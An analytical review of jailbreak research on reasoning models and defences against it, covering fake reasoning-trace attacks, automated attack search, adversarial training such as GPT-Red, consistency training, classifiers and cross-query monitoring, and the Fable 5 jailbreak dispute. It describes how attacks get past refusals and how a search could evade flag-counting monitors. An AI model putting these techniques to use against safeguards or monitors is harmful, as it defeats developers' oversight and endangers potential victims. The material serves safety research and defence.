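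Other comparisons confirm that training a model to reason can make it less safe. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models with the instruction-following models that developers built them from. On a set of adversarial prompts, the average safety score (100% minus the attack success rate) fell from 80% to 20%, while accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose from 50% to 71%.

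The reasoning models had not become more compliant in general. Those trained on written reasoning refused 83% of ordinary questions about ethics, compared with 0.5% for the originals. Kini and colleagues attribute such changes to a general drift away from the original model's behaviour. That drift could weaken refusals even if the reasoning itself did no harm. Their comparison can't separate the two effects, because the models differ in both reasoning and drift.

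A comparison from 2025 found almost no overall difference. Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025), in *Weakest Link in the Chain*, tested three pairs of models with 35 attack probes. The attacks succeeded 42.51% of the time on the reasoning models and 45.53% on the others. The results varied widely by type of attack:

| Attack type | Probes | Non-reasoning models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
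| Tree of attacks (TAP) | 1 | 30.8% | 63.0% |
| Adversarial suffix | 1 | 7.7% | 29.9% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 17 | 37.6% | 41.5% |
| Terminal control codes | 2 | 49.4% | 53.2% |
| Prompt injection | 6 | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| Malware requests | 4 | 84.4% | 65.5% |
| Malicious web scripts | 4 | 33.1% | 4.4% |

The overall advantage for reasoning models depends on the mix of probes. If the seven probe types counted equally, the reasoning models would average 45.1% and the others 44.4%, which reverses the order. The reasoning models also did worse on role-play, suffixes and TAP, the three types that most resemble the wrappers in jailbreak research.

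That pattern doesn't hold across the pairs, so it doesn't clearly favour the reasoning explanation. With TAP, success rose from 3.7% to 81.5% between DeepSeek's two models and from 40.7% to 81.5% between the Qwen models, but fell from 48.1% to 25.9% between the Llama models. These percentages all fit 27 trials per model, so the DeepSeek figures would be 1 and 22 successes.

The pairs are also poorly matched. The Qwen pair compares a reasoning model with a coding model, and the Llama pair compares a 49-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA with a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. Krishna and colleagues show that a single figure for the safety of reasoning models would be misleading, but their comparisons can't isolate what reasoning contributes to the differences.

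### AE-CoT on models without a trace

If AE-CoT's imitation traces exploited something specific to reasoning, they should work poorly on models that don't write a trace. Li and colleagues sent the best prompts their search had found on Grok-3, unchanged, to five models they describe as non-reasoning. They did the same with H-CoT, the fixed-template attack.

| Target model | AE-CoT prompts | H-CoT prompts |
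|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 84% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 100% | 90% |
| Qwen3-235B | 90% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100% | 90% |

The label "non-reasoning" doesn't fit the whole group, because Qwen3-235B and a version of Gemini 2.5 were also among the reasoning models in the main AE-CoT test. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo are the informative cases, since neither writes a separate trace before its answer.

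Each prompt had up to ten tries, and a reply needed only 3 out of 5 to pass, so the results don't show that the prompts were reliable. Older models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo are easier to jailbreak in general, so these rates can't show whether the prompts work better or worse without reasoning.

They do show that the prompts can work without a reasoning stage. An imitation reasoning trace in a user's message can act as an ordinary instruction that gives the model a plan to follow. This fits AE-CoT's ablation on o1-mini, where the initial rewording of the request contributed much more than the evolutionary search.

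Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that AE-CoT exploits the structure of the target's reasoning. They point out that the attack still mostly worked when they limited the length of replies. That rules out the possibility that the attack works merely by making replies longer, but general instruction following could still explain its success.

### Reasoning switched on and off

The withheld template from the 23-model test gives the most direct comparison because several models ran both with reasoning and with it off or at its lowest setting. Reasoning made the template much less successful on Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but hardly changed its success on DeepSeek V3.2 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

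Yong and Bach cite earlier research that found the opposite, with open reasoning models becoming much safer when they were prevented from thinking. Differences in training could explain the conflict. Reasoning helps a model that has learned to check for harm as it reasons, but a model that has learned only to solve problems may treat a harmful request as another problem to solve.

The evidence supports the fairly narrow claim that a model's answer depends heavily on the conclusions in its reasoning trace, so an attacker who can plant or provoke a false conclusion can often get past a refusal. The experiments on gpt-oss-20b and s1.1-7B are the best support because they changed the reasoning while keeping the request the same. There is also good evidence that reasoning training can erode safety if developers don't include safety examples.

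There is much weaker support for the claims that reasoning models are generally easier to jailbreak and that longer traces weaken refusals in models trained to reason about safety. Chain-of-Thought Hijacking would be a good attack to use in a decisive test. Researchers could run it on a model whose reasoning can be switched on and off, test plain requests in both settings, and add a condition that replaces the puzzle with other text of the same length. If the wrapper lost most of its effect with reasoning off, the trace would be the weak point. If the replacement text worked just as well as the puzzle, the problem would be prompt length.

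## Defences and what search contributes to them

A developer can train a model on the attacks a search finds without knowing why they work. It is harder to make the model refuse attacks the search did not find, and to do so without making it refuse legitimate requests too.

### Training on discovered attacks

Liang and colleagues tried this with AutoRAN, their search method, which uses a small attacker model to write and revise prompts. They collected 500 successful attacks, set some aside for testing, and added an equal amount of data meant to prevent unnecessary refusals. They trained a reward model on these examples to score replies, then used its scores in reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model. For comparison, they trained another copy on the original harmful requests without AutoRAN's wrappers.

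| Version of Qwen3-8B | Success of plain harmful requests | Success of AutoRAN attacks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22% | 100% | 9.2% |
| Trained on the original requests | 11% | 76% | 11.6% |
| Trained on AutoRAN attacks | 4% | 8% | 10.8% |

The last column comes from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Training on AutoRAN attacks reduced their success by 92% and raised wrongful refusals by only 1.6 percentage points.

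However, the test attacks used the same template as the training attacks. Liang and colleagues then trained a stronger version on 1,000 attacks from four templates and tested it on those four and on four new ones. Attacks with the familiar templates succeeded 6% to 10% of the time, compared with 86% to 92% for attacks with the new ones. The model had mostly learned to recognise particular styles of wrapper, so an attacker could get past the defence by changing the template.

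### GPT-Red

An attacker that keeps changing its methods should produce more varied training material. OpenAI built one and described it in *GPT-Red* in July 2026. GPT-Red is a model trained with reinforcement learning alongside a group of defender models. In each scenario, it controls part of what a defender reads, such as an email or a banner on a web page. GPT-Red earns a reward for causing a failure, and the defenders earn one for resisting the attack and completing their original task.

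In simplified form, let F be 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 otherwise, and let T be 1 if the defender completes its task and 0 otherwise. Then

attacker's reward = F
defender's reward = (1 − F) + T

A defender that refuses every request resists every attack but earns a reward of only 1 out of 2. Once the defenders can resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red stops earning reward for it and has to find another.

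OpenAI used as much computing power to train its attacker, GPT-Red, as for some of its largest post-training runs. After training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. In a copy of the prompt-injection competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, it found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered attacks that contain a fake reasoning trace, similar to AE-CoT's imitation traces. The success rate of these attacks reached at least 95% on GPT-5.1 but is below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

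The published results mainly concern prompt injection and may be weak evidence about jailbreaks. An agent using RedDarwin's library jailbroke GPT-5.6 Sol on every request in its test. One possible reason is that a model can learn to ignore instructions in emails and web pages because they don't come from its user, whereas the harmful instructions in a jailbreak come from the user, whom the model should normally obey.

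A jailbreak prompt also usually lacks a legitimate task, so a defender trained only on jailbreaks could get a perfect score by refusing everything. Its training therefore needs separate harmless requests. OpenAI says that it tested GPT-5.6 for excessive refusals and that the model's normal capabilities did not suffer, but its announcement gives no refusal rates.

### Harmless requests in the same wrappers

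The choice of harmless requests matters too. If every training prompt with a fictional setting is harmful, a model can do well in training by refusing all fiction. In *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) therefore put harmful and harmless requests into the same seven families of wrapper. They call this intent-group supervision because each group contains different versions of a request with the same intent.

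Their training set has 250 harmful requests, each in seven wrappers and two plain forms, and 500 harmless requests, each in seven wrappers. For a wrapped prompt, the model learns to restate the request without its wrapper and then give the response it originally gave to the plain request, which is a refusal if the request is harmful.

Wu and colleagues developed two versions of the method. WIFA-Boost puts safety first, adding a second round of training on the harmful examples and the harmless requests without wrappers. The other version, A-GCRT, penalises the model for treating the same request differently in different wrappers. It takes three versions of a request and calculates a score for each at the point where the response begins:

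s = highest score of any refusal word − highest score of any answering word

A positive s means that the model leans towards refusing. If s̄ is the average of the three scores, the penalty for a harmful request is

(1/3) × Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)² + γ × max(0, m − s̄)

The first term penalises differences between wrappers. The second pushes the average up to at least m, and γ sets its weight. For a harmless request, the second term pushes the average down to −m or lower.

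Suppose m is 5, γ is 1 and a harmful request scores 4, 1 and −2. The average is 1, so the penalty is 6 + 4 = 10. If all three scores were −2, the first term would be 0 even though the model leaned towards answering every time, but the second term would be 7.

Wu and colleagues tested both versions on 15 attack families absent from training. The table lists attack success rates, followed by the change in wrongful refusals in percentage points.

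| Model | Original success | WIFA-Boost | A-GCRT | Change in refusals, WIFA-Boost | Change in refusals, A-GCRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.3% | 9.5% | 16.8% | +30.3 | −8.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.9% | 2.2% | 2.9% | +33.4 | +8.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.5% | 17.4% | 17.5% | +20.8 | +12.4 |
| Average | 47.2% | 9.7% | 12.4% | +28.1 | +4.0 |

OR-Bench-Hard measures wrongful refusals using harmless requests that models often refuse. With WIFA-Boost, Qwen refused 56% of them, up from 25.7%. A-GCRT gave nearly as much protection on average, with far fewer wrongful refusals. Both versions also lowered Qwen's and Llama's scores on a school mathematics test by five to seven points.

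A-GCRT's best result may be hard to reproduce. Qwen wrongly refused 17.4% of requests when m was 5, but 29.3% when m was 2.5 and 49.4% when m was 7.5. Wu and colleagues say they chose 5 before trying the other values.

It is also unclear whether wrapping the harmless requests reduces wrongful refusals, as it was partly meant to. In one comparison on Qwen, the wrapped versions raised correct refusals from 47.5% to 63.6%, but also wrongful ones from 52.9% to 69.7%. However, OR-Bench-Hard doesn't test this directly, because its requests don't come in jailbreak wrappers.

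The results on new attacks look far better than those of AutoRAN's defence on new templates, but the tests were very different. None of the three models is a reasoning model, and the attacks had succeeded only about half the time to begin with. Wu and colleagues also ran two searches directly against each trained model. GCG succeeded 8.9% of the time with WIFA-Boost and 21.8% with A-GCRT, while a random search succeeded 12.7% and 21.3% of the time, respectively. A useful further test would be an attacker model that rewrites whole prompts, as AutoRAN's does.

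### Consistency training

Consistency training also teaches a model to respond to a wrapped request as it would to the plain one. For a plain request q and a wrapped version w(q), it minimises

loss = E[ d( f(q), f(w(q)) ) ]

where f is some output or internal state of the model and d measures the difference. If f is the output, the model learns to give its own plain-request response to the wrapped request as well. Other versions match internal activations or attention.

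Of the versions Gautam and colleagues compared, matching attention reduced jailbreaks the most, although its lead over an earlier method that matched activations was within the margin of error. Only matching outputs worked against prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply. On two models, it removed all the extra compliance that the prefilled words had caused. Matching outputs might also help against inserted reasoning traces, which make the model continue from text it didn't write, as prefills do.

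Matching outputs on jailbreak data also made a model less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with a user's mistaken views. But training on one problem can make another worse. When Gautam and colleagues used the internal versions to reduce a model's frustration after repeated rejection, the model refused harmful requests less reliably.

Consistency training also depends on how the model handles plain harmful requests. If the model answers one, the training teaches it to answer the wrapped version too. Qwen3-8B complied with 22% of plain requests in AutoRAN's test, so a developer would have to correct those responses first.

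### Simple defences against AE-CoT

Developers can also add defences without retraining the model. Li and colleagues tested four against AE-CoT, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the target.

| Defence | Success rate | Harm score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96 |
| Limit on reply length | 90% | 60 |
| Less randomness in replies | 98% | 90 |
| Safety reminder | 90% | 84 |
| Additional safety check | 90% | 88 |
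| All four | 60% | 52 |

If each defence blocked its share of requests independently, the attack success rate against all four would be 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.90, or 71%. The actual rate was 60%, which is somewhat better for the defender, but with about 50 requests the difference could be due to chance. The length limit was more useful than the 90% attack success rate against it suggests, because it lowered the harm score by more than a third.

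AE-CoT's repeated attempts also make these defences look weaker than they are against a single prompt. With 30 independent attempts per request, a defence could block more than nine in ten attempts and the attack would still succeed on 90% of requests.

A stricter system prompt worked much better against AutoRAN. Liang and colleagues told the model to put safety before helpfulness and be suspicious of educational framings. AutoRAN's success rate fell from 100% to 20% on Qwen3-8B and from 96% to 8% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But wrongful refusals on XSTest more than doubled, from 10.8% to 25.3% on Qwen3-8B and from 9.6% to 22.1% on Claude. The researchers also wrote the prompt with exact knowledge of how AutoRAN worked, which a developer facing a new attack would lack.

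### Hiding the reasoning trace

Hiding the trace removes a signal attackers can use, but it made little difference to AutoRAN. It also stops outside researchers from checking whether a model recognised a request as harmful, reached a false conclusion or wrote harmful details before refusing.

A developer can still monitor hidden traces itself and share them with selected testers. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute access to the reasoning of its internal safety monitors, along with prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with some guardrails removed. Such access helps testers find weaknesses without giving every attacker the same information, but researchers without it can't check the results.

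### Classifiers and monitoring across queries

A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that looks for harmful requests or replies and can block them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company uses classifiers to stop its Claude Fable 5 model from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless. Because of this safety margin, a jailbreak can get past a classifier without reaching anything dangerous, but legitimate users get more refusals.

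A classifier that examines one exchange at a time can miss patterns that span several exchanges. An automated attack by the UK AI Security Institute got past deployed classifiers but set off many flags during its search. A developer who counts flags across queries could therefore catch such a search even if the final prompt isn't flagged.

In a hypothetical example, a classifier flags 30% of an attacker's queries and 1% of a legitimate user's. If the developer investigates any account with at least four flags in 30 queries, it catches the attacker 99% of the time and investigates about two in 10,000 legitimate users. Investigating after a single flag would affect 26% of legitimate users.

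Such monitoring requires the developer to keep records. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic explains that it retains Fable customers' data for 30 days for this purpose and acknowledges that the policy has caused difficulties with customers. OpenAI has also made its safeguards better at assessing several conversations together, and is stricter with accounts it considers higher-risk.

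Counting flags works best against long searches. An attack that usually needs only a query or two, such as AutoRAN, would rarely produce four flags. An attacker could also spread a search across many accounts, or develop a wrapper on another model and send only the finished version to the target.

### What developers and outside testers have found

On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share of requests not refused fell by nearly four fifths. The GPT-6 Astra system card also reports greater robustness over longer interactions, based on offline tests and on jailbreak testing by OpenAI staff and outsiders.

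In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. This does not rule out less severe ones. Fable 5.1 blocks fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch, but its safeguards still trigger more often than Claude Opus 5's.

Outside tests also show improvement. 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for AI vulnerabilities, tried the jailbreaks in its catalogue on three Claude models. It found 130 that worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, although it had to cut the Fable 5 test short. The company has a commercial interest in the subject, and its catalogue contains only known attacks.

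New attacks can still work on a wide range of requests. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, experts at the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied, including in tasks where the model acted as an agent over several turns.

How long an attack takes to develop can be more informative than whether one exists. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Companies invest more in protecting against some harms than others, so a model can be robust on the requests in its system card and still be easy to jailbreak on others.

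### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a disagreement about the severity of one jailbreak led Anthropic to withdraw two models. It had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to trusted partners. On June 12, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either one. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

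The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, which Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, to review. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* gives her account. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then turned its output into scripts that tested the fixes, which took several manual steps.

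The government considered this much more serious. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead on AI, thought the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, later told Congress that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

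Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said that no tester had found a universal one in thousands of hours of testing before release. It later acknowledged that Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. But it found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

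The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Whether a jailbreak is universal depends on how many kinds of harmful request it unlocks, whereas Sacks was describing how dangerous the output was. The public evidence favours Anthropic on universality. Asking the model to fix code may work on many programs, but it unlocks only one kind of task and can't be used as a wrapper for other cyber requests.

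The evidence on danger is less complete. Anthropic's comparison with other models is strong evidence that the jailbreak gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but Anthropic ran it and had an interest in the result. Moussouris reached a similar conclusion after reading the report. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that dozens of security experts also signed an open letter against the restrictions, but Moussouris notes that her colleagues had not read the report. A test of a security fix may have to trigger the flaw, so the same script can serve both defence and attack.

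Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) states that users bypassed the cyberattack restriction within days. This is fair in that a safeguard blocked one request and let through a reworded version, but it doesn't show that Fable 5 would assist with cyberattacks in general. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic disputed a separate claim of a jailbreak soon after launch.

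Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and access resumed the next day. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which partly supports Moussouris's warning that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. Moussouris later argued that overly strict guardrails leave software flaws undiscovered because the people trying to fix them can't get help.

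With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic is now drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It has four criteria:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could find or obtain it

On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. It might score fairly high on the last, because it required only an ordinary request. A single label such as "narrow" does not show these differences.

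### Hosted and open-weight models

The Fable 5 dispute also shows how much control a company has over a model it hosts. Anthropic withdrew the model within hours and added a new classifier in under three weeks. Developers of open-weight models cannot withdraw or update copies that people have already downloaded.

Safety training stays in the weights, so it offers more protection to an open model than an external classifier, which users can leave out. But users can also remove safety training, as AutoRAN's attacker model illustrates. Someone who can do this doesn't need a jailbreak wrapper for that model, but can still use the altered model to attack hosted ones.

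Moussouris expects many open-weight and foreign models to match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months. If that happens, restrictions on hosted models will do less to keep these capabilities from attackers, while legitimate users will still be wrongly refused.

### Disclosure and publishing attack code

Researchers who find a jailbreak can report it privately, publish it, or do one and then the other. Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. A private report gives the developer of a hosted model time to respond before others can use the attack. If the model is open-weight, delaying publication protects only people who switch to a newer version.

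A fix may also cover only part of the weakness, as it did for the model trained on AutoRAN's templates. Developers would learn more from a report that includes several variations, or from running the search themselves.

Liang and colleagues published AutoRAN's code. The main argument for publishing it is that other researchers can check the results and test new defences against the same attack. This is useful because an attack's success rate can change as much as AutoRAN's did when Zhao and colleagues tested it. Published code also helps smaller developers, who may lack the resources to build something like GPT-Red.

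The argument against publication is that attackers can use the code too. RedDarwin and DARWIN both built on published attacks, so publication can help an attacker even after developers have blocked the original wrapper.

Researchers can publish some parts of their work and withhold others. Wu and colleagues plan to release their code and overall results but remove details that could help cause harm. Li and colleagues replaced the harmful parts of their published example with placeholders. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys and does not release it, which limits misuse but prevents outsiders from checking its results. When a search works on current models, the strongest case is for publishing the method, test conditions and defence results, while giving working wrappers and attack code only to developers and trusted testers.
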